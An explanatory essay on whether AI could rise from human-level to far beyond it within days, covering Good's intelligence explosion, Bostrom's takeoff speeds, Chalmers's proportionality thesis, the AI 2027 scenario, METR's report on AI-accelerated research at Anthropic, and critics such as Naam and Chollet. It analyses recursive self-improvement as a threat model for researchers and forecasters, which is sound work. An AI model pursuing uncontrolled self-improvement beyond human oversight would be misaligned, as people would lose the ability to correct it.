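# Fast takeoff from the first human-level AI, and the objection that human level is the wrong threshold

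## What a fast takeoff is, and what "human level" could mean

The idea of a fast takeoff in artificial intelligence (AI), in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person and could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor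 Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

Others who discussed Good's speculation include Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Marvin Minsky, according to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012). The event is popularly called the technological singularity, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom complains "has been used confusedly in many disparate senses". Good's narrower term, "intelligence explosion", refers to a process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an ever faster rate.

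The 1965 definition sets a very high bar. Good's machine does not match a clever person, it far surpasses all of them. Three years earlier he had put the starting point much lower. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a "baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was itself constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, he wrote, science would develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had before. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

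The familiar modern story follows the 1962 version. It begins with an artificial scientist, an AI that can do a human researcher's work, including AI research, and that builds a cleverer one. But the 1965 inference, as it stands, does not cover that case. It is about a machine better than all its designers, which can obviously improve on their work, whereas a machine that only equals one of them seems to add just one more designer.

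### Takeoff and its speeds

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary now used to discuss AI takeoff. He uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and he classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

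The length of a takeoff matters because it limits what people could do in response. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, universities could train new experts, and people could try one approach after another. A moderate takeoff would leave time to use existing institutions but probably not to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, nearly everything would depend on preparations made beforehand. Bostrom concedes that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened. His nearest parallels are the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, and even the quicker of those took decades to centuries. The boundaries are also loose, since the story in which machines leave humanity behind "within days or months" covers both his fast and moderate cases.

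Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, compares his 2018 definition with Bostrom's. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. It could be over in a few years, and Bostrom would call it moderate, so some of the apparent disagreement about speed is only a difference in definitions.

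The two measures can also diverge in practice. The same review notes that an AI system might improve very quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside barely changed, because the developer had not yet released it. That could be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's time-based measure, though outsiders would see little of it until the developer released the system.

### Whose level?

Bostrom draws the takeoff as a curve showing the capability of the best AI system over time, and the curve crosses several horizontal lines. The lowest is the human baseline: what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. The takeoff starts there. Higher up comes the civilisation baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff ends at what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above that combined capability.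 (Somewhere on the way he also marks a crossover, after which most of the improvement in the AI comes from the AI rather than from people.)

So the standard account of takeoff already contains both an individual and a collective threshold. People dispute whether the rate of progress changes at either one.

Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 levels. People in later years have better tools, including better AI, and may themselves exceed those levels. An AI could therefore match all of humanity in 2014 and still be weaker than the humanity of its own time. Judging whether machines will outpace people requires comparing AI with people at the time as well as with the 2014 baselines.

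The individual baseline also depends on other people's work. Bostrom's representative adult has a computer and access to the world's published knowledge, and without these the baseline would be much lower.

The average adult is a strange standard for an argument about research, since the average adult cannot improve an AI system. Other definitions are based on occupations. Müller and Bostrom define "high-level machine intelligence" as an AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested a more precise version, in which the machine must do 95 per cent of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median-skilled worker in each, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost.

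This is a sensible way to pin down a forecast, but "human level" in this sense may imply little about an intelligence explosion. AI research could be among the 5 per cent of occupations that the machine fails at. The cost condition is looser still. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, a machine that does the same work for $2 billion passes the test, and every laboratory would go on hiring people. But the test also requires far more than any human can do, because nobody is competent at 95 per cent of occupations. A single system with every human skill, each at the level of an ordinary practitioner, would already have a superhuman range of abilities.

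AI may reach human level in different skills at different times. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, systems that far exceed people in restricted applications but fall far below them elsewhere. If AI develops this way, many of its skills will be well beyond human level by the time the last one reaches it, and calling the result "human-level" would be misleading.

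For the argument from Good onwards, the most important sense of "human level" is the level of a research scientist. That could mean a typical scientist or a Newton, and the difference could be large. The highest standard is humanity's combined ability, with research groups, companies and whole scientific fields in between. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, covers the chapter in which Bostrom treats collective superintelligence as one form of superintelligence. But when Bostrom (1998) first defined the word, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he compared a superintelligence with the best individual human brains. A machine could meet that definition and still be far less capable than humanity as a whole.

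It is also unclear what counts as one machine in the comparison. Good expected machines to link up and to have an advantage over human committees, whose members are limited to slow speech. With tight enough links, he thought, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Suppose a laboratory runs a thousand instances (running copies) of one AI model, each about as good as one researcher. One person might call this a single artificial scientist at human level, and another might call it a research community.

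IQ scores don't settle these questions, because they only rank people within a human population. Test makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Someone who scores 130 is two standard deviations above average and did better than about 98 per cent of people. The score doesn't measure how much more that person can do than someone who scores 100, so "ten times smarter" doesn't mean ten times the score.

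An IQ of 1,000 or 10,000 has no meaning for an AI, because no human performance exists to define such a score. If scores follow the bell curve all the way up, the highest-ranked person among eight billion would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 300 would mean outranking all but roughly one person in 10<sup>40</sup>, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. An older formula divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. That formula produces high scores more easily, but it can't define a score of 1,000 either, because adults do not keep getting better at the tests decade after decade, and so no age has a typical performance that would match the score.

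Because intelligence has no unit, the shape of a takeoff depends on how ability is measured. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with computers. Suppose computing power doubles every year, and each doubling lets a computer predict the weather one more day ahead. The computer's ability grows exponentially if measured by how many square roots it can compute in a given time, but linearly if measured by how far ahead it can forecast. Both descriptions are correct, so no one can assess a claim that AI will soon be a thousand times more intelligent than people unless it is tied to a particular task.

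### Three separate questions

People who disagree about fast takeoff often conflate three issues. The first is the threshold, meaning which system AI must match before progress changes. That system might be one capable researcher (the individual threshold), the whole group of people and tools that now improves AI (the collective threshold), or something else. The second is speed, meaning how fast AI improves once it passes the threshold. The third is the lead, meaning whether one project stays ahead of everyone else or many advance together.

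Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), observes that a takeoff can be fast and still be continuous with earlier trends, spread over many actors with none far ahead, and driven by something other than AI improving AI, such as a sudden surge in spending on computer chips. Someone could also hold that takeoff begins only once AI matches an entire research community, and that it would then be over in a week. The date is a separate question too, since someone could consistently think that human-level AI is a century away and that the takeoff from it will last only a few hours.

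The best-known debate on the subject shows how easily the questions of speed and lead merge. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". In Yudkowsky's version, a single project's AI rapidly outpaces the rest of the world, which is a claim about both speed and the lead. When Hanson later criticized Bostrom's book, he mainly disputed the lead, because he doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. Showing that progress would be fast does not answer this objection, since the whole world might speed up together.

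### The main positions

Yudkowsky thinks a single AI project could improve its system so quickly that nobody else would keep up. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. The philosopher David Chalmers has restated Good's inference as a step-by-step argument.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that large systems of interacting parts tend to improve in small steps, and that the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. Critics of the human-level threshold say that companies and the scientific community are already more capable than any individual and already improve themselves, so an AI that matches one person shouldn't trigger anything special. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expects slower processes to hold progress back however fast machines think.

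Others accept that progress could accelerate sharply but tie the change to something other than a single AI that matches one person. On one view, the threshold is a whole community of AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, ties it to AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour, which would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Christiano expects the acceleration to show up in the world economy before the most dramatic changes arrive. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects a soft takeoff in which many sectors of society adjust together to incremental advances, though he doesn't rule out that a single project might get far ahead of the rest. Some doubt that there is a single threshold, because AI surpasses people at different tasks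 at different times.

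## The case for a fast takeoff: each artificial scientist builds a better one

Getting a fast takeoff from an AI that only equals one good researcher takes more steps than Good's inference from 1965. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone builds an AI that matches a good human researcher, including at research on AI.
2. Designing an AI is research, so this AI can work on its own successor.
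3. A better designer makes a better design, so each AI can build one that is more capable than itself.
4. Each step takes no longer than the one before it.
5. The process meets no limit until AI is far beyond human ability.

The first three premises imply a series of ever better machines, but not how long the series takes or where it ends. All three could be true without a fast takeoff if each step took thirty years, or if the series stopped at a machine slightly cleverer than Einstein.

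There is also a gap between premises 1 and 3, because an AI that only equals one of its builders won't necessarily build something better than they did. Defenders of the argument answer that people will keep improving the AI, so it won't stay at human level for long. They also answer that software with a researcher's skill has advantages over that researcher from the first day.

### Climbing the IQ scale

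Popular accounts of a fast takeoff often use IQ scores. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a standard AI textbook, gave an example in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He imagined an AI with an IQ of 150 that does AI research, finds better algorithms or hardware designs, and uses them to raise its own IQ to 170. It is then better at the research, and the next round takes it to 250.

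Russell himself said that the number is "not really an IQ". Even as an illustration, though, his example assumes more than premise 3 claims, because the gains grow from round to round. The first round multiplies the score by about 1.13 and the second by about 1.47. If the second round had only matched the first, the AI would have reached about 193.

It is harder to say what level of intelligence would start this process. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) approached the question by separating thinking faster from thinking better. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, ordinary progress in computer chips would let the same software run 1,000 times as fast as a person for the same price. It could read a book in a second, take a university course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But speed doesn't remove limits on what a mind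 can understand. Hall wrote that chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it.

He therefore asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff. He chose 140 because he thought a research scientist needs roughly that score, and because about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. (The match is rough, since only about 0.4 per cent of people score 140 or more.)

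Hall's main evidence for some such threshold is the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two species have almost the same genes, yet people live all over the planet and chimpanzees are endangered. He infers that our ancestors crossed a mental watershed. He may be right, but language and teaching let each human generation build on the last, which might explain much of the difference without any watershed in individual minds. The IQ figure is even weaker evidence because, as Hall concedes, the tests measure skills that correlate with innovative ability, not the ability itself.

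Still, Hall's question is a good reason for premise 1 to specify a capable researcher. Hall went further and concluded that even one AI at a scientist's level would not be enough without a community of them.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) replaces the scores with three levels. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

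Chalmers argues that human-level AI would soon lead to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any human, if people built it by a method they could improve. He calls such a method extendible. Computing products soon become obsolete because their makers can improve the methods that produced them. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at it. Neither is brain emulation, because copying a human brain into software more accurately only produces a better copy. But if people reach human-level AI through machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and they should soon have AI+.

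This expectation seems reasonable, but it gives human level no special role. The people who built the AI then build the AI+, and the human-level AI does not have to help. On Chalmers's account, the explosion itself begins once a machine exceeds its creator. He also allows that it could begin well below human level, if someone built a system that could improve itself but was otherwise limited.

Chalmers makes Good's inference precise for the last step, from AI+ to AI++. Suppose a designer can build a machine with 1.1 times its own ability. Suppose also that whenever one system is more able than another, the best machine it can build is better than the best the other can build, by at least the same proportion. Then the first machine can build one with 1.21 times the designer's ability, which can build one with 1.33 times, and so on. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred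 times as able as the designer.

Chalmers calls the second supposition the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It is a stricter form of premise 3. The ability could be programming instead of intelligence, provided that better programmers can create still better programmers. This avoids the trouble with units of intelligence, but an AI whose programming ability exploded might not get much better at science or politics. Chalmers considers this an open question, though he suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the result interesting.

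The proportionality thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this series continued forever, the gains would total only about 21 per cent.

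Chalmers replies that modest differences in ability seem to make large differences in results, even among people. His example is Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. This is some evidence for a large gain at one point on the scale of ability, but much weaker evidence that gains would still be as large twenty generations later, after earlier designers had found the easier improvements. Twenty-seven authors commented on Chalmers's paper in a special issue of the journal that published it, but none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which mildly disappointed him.

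The thesis doesn't imply a fast takeoff. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the step from AI+ to AI++, but he adds a separate premise to support a quick succession of steps, that such systems will run on hardware much faster than ours. He also sets aside anything that would stop people or machines from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine. He thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or active prevention.

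### What software has that a brain lacks

Muehlhauser and Salamon support the other answer to how the first artificial scientist gets ahead. They list seven advantages that a machine could have over a human mind:

- **Computing resources.** A brain has to fit inside a skull, while an AI can use as much hardware as its owner can pay for.
- **Communication speed.** Electronic signals travel far faster than signals between neurons.
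- **Serial depth.** Neurons fire slowly, so a brain can perform few operations one after another in a short time. A computer can perform vastly more.
- **Duplicability.** The owner can copy a finished AI onto more hardware.
- **Editability.** Programmers, or the AI itself, can change its code directly.
- **Goal coordination.** Copies can share the same goals, whereas human colleagues often want different things.
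- **Improved rationality.** Designers might avoid many of the biases in human reasoning.

Editability matters most for premise 3. A neuroscientist who discovers how memory works can't rewire her own brain to improve her memory, but an AI that finds a fault in its own design can try a correction on a copy. The speed advantages matter for premise 4, because if an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, the thinking in each step takes a thousandth of the time.

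These are good reasons to doubt that an AI with exactly a researcher's skill would have only a researcher's output, but weaker reasons to expect a sudden change when AI reaches that skill level. Today's AI models already run on large amounts of hardware, work quickly and exist in many copies, and their developers can edit them. By the time an AI matches a good researcher, its developers will have had most of these advantages for years.

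### How long the generations take

A small model makes premise 4 easier to judge. Suppose the first artificial scientist needs T months to build its successor. Each generation solves a given design problem q times as fast as the generation before, and each new design problem is d times as hard as the last. Counting the first step as step 0, step n takes

T × (d/q)<sup>n</sup> months.

If d is smaller than q, each step is shorter than the last by the same proportion, and infinitely many steps take a total of T/(1 − d/q) months. The table shows the results for T = 24 months and q = 1.5.

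| Growth in difficulty (d) | First three steps (months) | Twelfth step | First twelve steps | Endless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 16, 10.7 | 8 days | 71 months | 72 months |
| 1.2 | 24, 19.2, 15.4 | 2 months | 112 months | 120 months |
| 1.5 | 24, 24, 24 | 24 months | 24 years | no finite time |
| 1.8 | 24, 28.8, 34.6 | 15 years | 79 years | no finite time |

Twelve steps multiply design speed by about 130, more than the hundredfold gain Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence.

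Premise 3 implies that q is greater than 1. Premise 4 requires d to be no greater than q, since otherwise the steps would lengthen. Premise 5 is the reason to expect twelve steps. Someone can accept that each artificial scientist builds a better one and still expect the process to take most of a century if they think d is 1.8 rather than 1.2. Which figure is closer depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, and people have to estimate that from evidence because thinking about what intelligence is won't settle it.

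The endless series of generations in the top row takes 72 months, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. With the same q and d, the series would finish within thirty days only if the first step took ten days or less. If Hall's thousandfold speed-up applied to every part of the work, the first step would take less than 18 hours and the whole series just over two days. If the AI had to wait for experiments, new chips or long training runs, the steps would take much longer, however fast it thought.

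Chalmers traces the idea of endless generations in a finite time to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In Yudkowsky's version, computing speed doubles after two years of work. Once AIs do the work at the new speed, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the whole series finishes within four years. This is the model above with q = 2 and d = 1. Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete", and his later work doesn't endorse the argument from hardware trends. Physics rules out a literal infinity, as Chalmers says, but human brains are probably far from the physical limits.

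Bostrom models the speed of takeoff, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows, as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of turning that effort into more intelligence. After a point called the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the optimisation power, so that power grows as the AI improves.

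That alone doesn't make the steps shorter. If optimisation power is proportional to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and each 50 per cent increase takes as long as the last. This is the third row of the table, where d = 1.5. (The model's d measures how much harder it becomes to improve an AI by the same percentage, whereas recalcitrance measures the effort for each added unit.) For the steps to shorten, recalcitrance has to fall as the AI improves. In the top row, doubling the AI's ability halves the effort needed to add each further unit.

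Bostrom gives some reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A single missing insight might be all that holds AI back, computers that could run a much better system might already exist, and an AI that has just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries. But an AI can make each of these gains only once, so they support a jump more than a long series of shrinking steps. Developers have also already largely used up the third, since they train current models on vast amounts of internet text.

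The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument's growth assumptions are its weakest part. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he reports that in Bostrom's model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Under ordinary exponential growth, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

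Thorstad also warns against assuming that very rapid growth will last. A well-known model from 1960 fitted past growth in the world's population and projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations has instead projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The comparison shows why premise 5 needs its own evidence, beyond a few quick steps, though it doesn't show that AI will level off too.

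### AI 2027 and the current pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario, is the best-known modern version of the argument. It divides the work of the artificial scientist into milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research better and faster than the best engineers, while people still choose which experiments to run. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments. It leads to a superintelligent AI researcher, far better at AI research than any human, and finally to AI that far exceeds people at every intellectual task. In the scenario, the coder arrives early in 2027 and the superintelligent researcher before the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

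The reasoning resembles the generation model. For each milestone, the authors estimated how long people alone would need to get there from the previous one, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. The chain is easier to check than a ladder of IQ scores because each milestone names a job. Hall had expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, since automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. In the scenario, programming comes first, and so far that looks right. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder here is an AI so useful that its developer would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software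 engineering.

The latest evidence on pace comes from a November 2026 report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmark scores. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain.

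The AI Futures Project has compared these figures with its scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. If METR is right, they conclude, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4 per cent chance.

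Their conclusion rests on one company and one index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't examine much of this.

If the figures are roughly right, they give some support to premise 4, since progress has sped up and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But no artificial scientist produced the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The feedback has therefore started even though premise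 1 is not yet true, much as Chalmers allowed.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. But even if the staff overestimated the effect threefold, their productivity would have risen much more than the pace of AI progress, so making researchers more productive may not speed up AI development by the same amount.

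According to the November update, all of its writers now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The update defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a much higher bar than the one in premise 1, because the AI has to replace a whole team. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down.

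## The objection that companies and science passed this threshold long ago

The argument from the first artificial scientist compares an AI with a single researcher, but laboratories build AIs, and they depend on computers, published papers, chip factories and the universities that train their staff. Many critics think this makes a runaway from human-level AI unlikely. They argue that people and tools improve technology together, and that a company or a scientific field does this far better than any of its members could alone. Companies and fields also use their output to improve themselves, as when better computers help engineers design better computers. Some have done so for decades or centuries without a runaway. An AI that improves technology about as well as one person would be weaker than many self-improving systems that already exist, so its arrival should not set off an explosion.

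People disagree about whether a company is superintelligent, but the argument only requires that companies improve technology better than individuals do. That is hard to deny, since nobody could design a modern processor alone. The last step, which predicts that there will be no runaway improvement because there has been none so far, is weaker.

### Intel and its chips

Ramez Naam, a software engineer, made this argument in 2010 using the chip maker Intel as an example, and Vinding (2020) quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel's engineers design each generation of processors on computers, which become more powerful as processors get faster. The engineers can then run more detailed simulations, and their design software can take over more of the work that hundreds of people do on each chip, which benefits the next generation.

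Naam observed that Intel's growth had slowed, although a loop like this might be expected to speed up. Google's growth had slowed too. Its revenue, workforce and number of servers were still rising rapidly, but by a smaller percentage than before. He thought most technology companies follow this pattern once they reach a reasonable size, because positive feedback eventually meets negative feedback in markets, as it does in nature.

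Company growth is an imperfect measure of self-improvement, though. A company that already sells most of the world's processors can't grow much faster than the demand for processors, however good its engineers become. A better test is how quickly the chips improved. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law). The doublings did not come faster, even though the designers had better computers each time. In the generation model from the previous section, this is the case where d = q, meaning design problems get harder exactly as fast as the designers get better. The real case was less favourable than that, because keeping up with Moore's law has become more expensive, as Open Philanthropy notes. With a fixed budget and a fixed number of engineers, Intel's doublings would presumably have taken longer and longer.

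So Naam's example still holds under a different measure, and it is good evidence against the view that self-improvement must run away. It is weaker evidence about AI, because faster chips sped up only part of the work. Engineers still had to decide what to simulate and how to interpret the results, and they thought no faster in 2010 than in 1980.

The same reasoning applies to organisations that don't make computers. A bank can hire analysts, buy better software and reorganise its management, and each of these makes it better at choosing the next improvement. If it can raise enough money, it can pay for AI research too. But any organisation that could easily have made itself vastly more powerful would probably have done so by now, so most must run into some limit. The limit might be that they consist largely of people, which would not hold back an AI, or it might be something that an AI would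 run into as well.

Vinding favours the second explanation. He points out that even the largest company contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on it entirely. He doubts that software engineers are the main bottleneck in building better machines. Even if they were, and the world suddenly had a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy would soon limit progress. He concludes that whether intelligence can explode is basically the same question as whether the economy can.

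I think most defenders of a fast takeoff would answer that this goes too far, because AI software might improve a great deal on existing computers. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes the two explosions as separate stages. AI models first develop more capable models, and the resulting abundance of intelligence may then boost other technologies and the production of goods and services. Vinding is right to equate the two explosions only if the first stage stalls early.

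Vinding's best evidence for this possibility is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or declined slightly. He also points out that most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double it only once or twice more, however intelligent they were. But this second point is about engines and power plants. Nobody knows how far today's AI software is from the best possible, and the gap could be very large.

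### Chollet and Chiang

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, gave the objection a more philosophical basis in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

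Chollet thinks that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and the rest of culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and faced few intellectual challenges. He thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, put into a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. Improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. Civilisation may one day build an AI cleverer than any one person, but Chollet doesn't think such an AI could build a better one by itself, because no person can do that either.

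*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, but techne, which is what lets people build computers, has grown enormously.

Chollet gives a wider range of examples than Naam. Robots help manufacture better robots, empires use their conquests to make further conquests, and investors reinvest their returns. Each process reinforces itself, but bottlenecks appear elsewhere in the system, or opponents react. His most important example is science, which may be the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. He argues that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics advances little faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved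 at a roughly constant rate for decades.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in a 2021 New Yorker article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang examined the idea of programs that endlessly design better versions of themselves and concluded that some of the fears about them are unwarranted. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole". De Vries quotes this claim and mostly agrees with it in *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the article.

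The claim seems right about the past. Civilisations could improve because they can change their schools, laws and tools, while individuals are stuck with the brains they have. But an AI can be edited, so in this respect it is more like a civilisation than a person.

### No explosion, or one that began long ago

Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, accepts nearly all of these premises but reaches a different conclusion. He agrees that people and machines together already form an intelligent system that improves itself, and he takes this to mean that the explosion Good predicted has already started.

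Much of Tyler's evidence comes from programming. When he learned to program, he wrote machine code by hand for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, most of it taken up by the screen. Programmers now write in high-level languages, which software translates into machine code. Software also tidies up code, detects errors and runs tests. Tyler expects machines to take over more and more of this work while people keep reviewing the results. He expects the reviews to become rarer as trust in the machines grows, so he foresees no moment when people suddenly stop being involved.

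He says the process began with the first brains. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago. Moravec also estimated that robot controllers double in complexity every year or two.

Tyler and Chollet disagree partly about what "explosion" means. If it covers anything that feeds on itself, then a savings account that earns compound interest counts as one. On the stricter definition given earlier, Tyler would have to show that progress is speeding up and that AI is the cause. But they also disagree about the facts. Chollet thinks progress is linear, so the next fifty years should bring roughly as much of it as the last fifty. Tyler thinks it compounds, and he expects it to be "already pretty rapid" by the time people are no longer involved.

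Neither of them expects a jump when the first AI equals a person. Their shared premises are therefore a better argument against a special threshold at human level than against rapid progress. Someone who accepts all the premises could still expect the world to change beyond recognition in a few years, as long as the change is gradual.

### The people in the loop

Yudkowsky's main reply is that all existing loops run through human brains, such as those of Intel's engineers, and these brains don't improve. There is also no quick way to upgrade them. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's survey of the options. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns, and drugs may offer a few easy gains before their returns diminish too. Genetic methods might become easier for a while, but the children born through them would still have to grow up.

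Bostrom also thinks that even if organisations suddenly began to gain efficiency at a much higher rate, the result could hardly be faster than a slow takeoff, because organisations that people run work on human timescales. It isn't obvious how slow those timescales have to be. A trading firm's computers buy and sell in a fraction of a second, but its staff take days or weeks to devise a new strategy, so improving the firm takes much longer than making a trade.

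If this reply is right, the absence of a runaway so far is little evidence against a future one, because the step that might allow it has never happened. Chollet disagrees, writing that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, a claim Yudkowsky finds startling. Yudkowsky guesses that AI might progress 50 times as fast if researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, even if they had access only to computers and not to new experiments in physics or biology. He thinks giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed them up by a factor of 5 at most.

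A little arithmetic shows how much these guesses assume. If a fraction f of the time in a project goes on things that faster thinking can't hurry, then thinking 1,000 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/1000).

A factor of 50 requires f to be about 2 per cent. If f is 20 per cent, the factor is 5, and if f is half, it is just under 2. Yudkowsky can defend a low f by saying that sped-up researchers would change how they work, and he expects them to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. The Anthropic figures in the previous section are very weak evidence for a higher f. If staff were really 12 times as productive while AI progress was 1.9 times as fast, then roughly half of the time went on things that their AI did not speed up.

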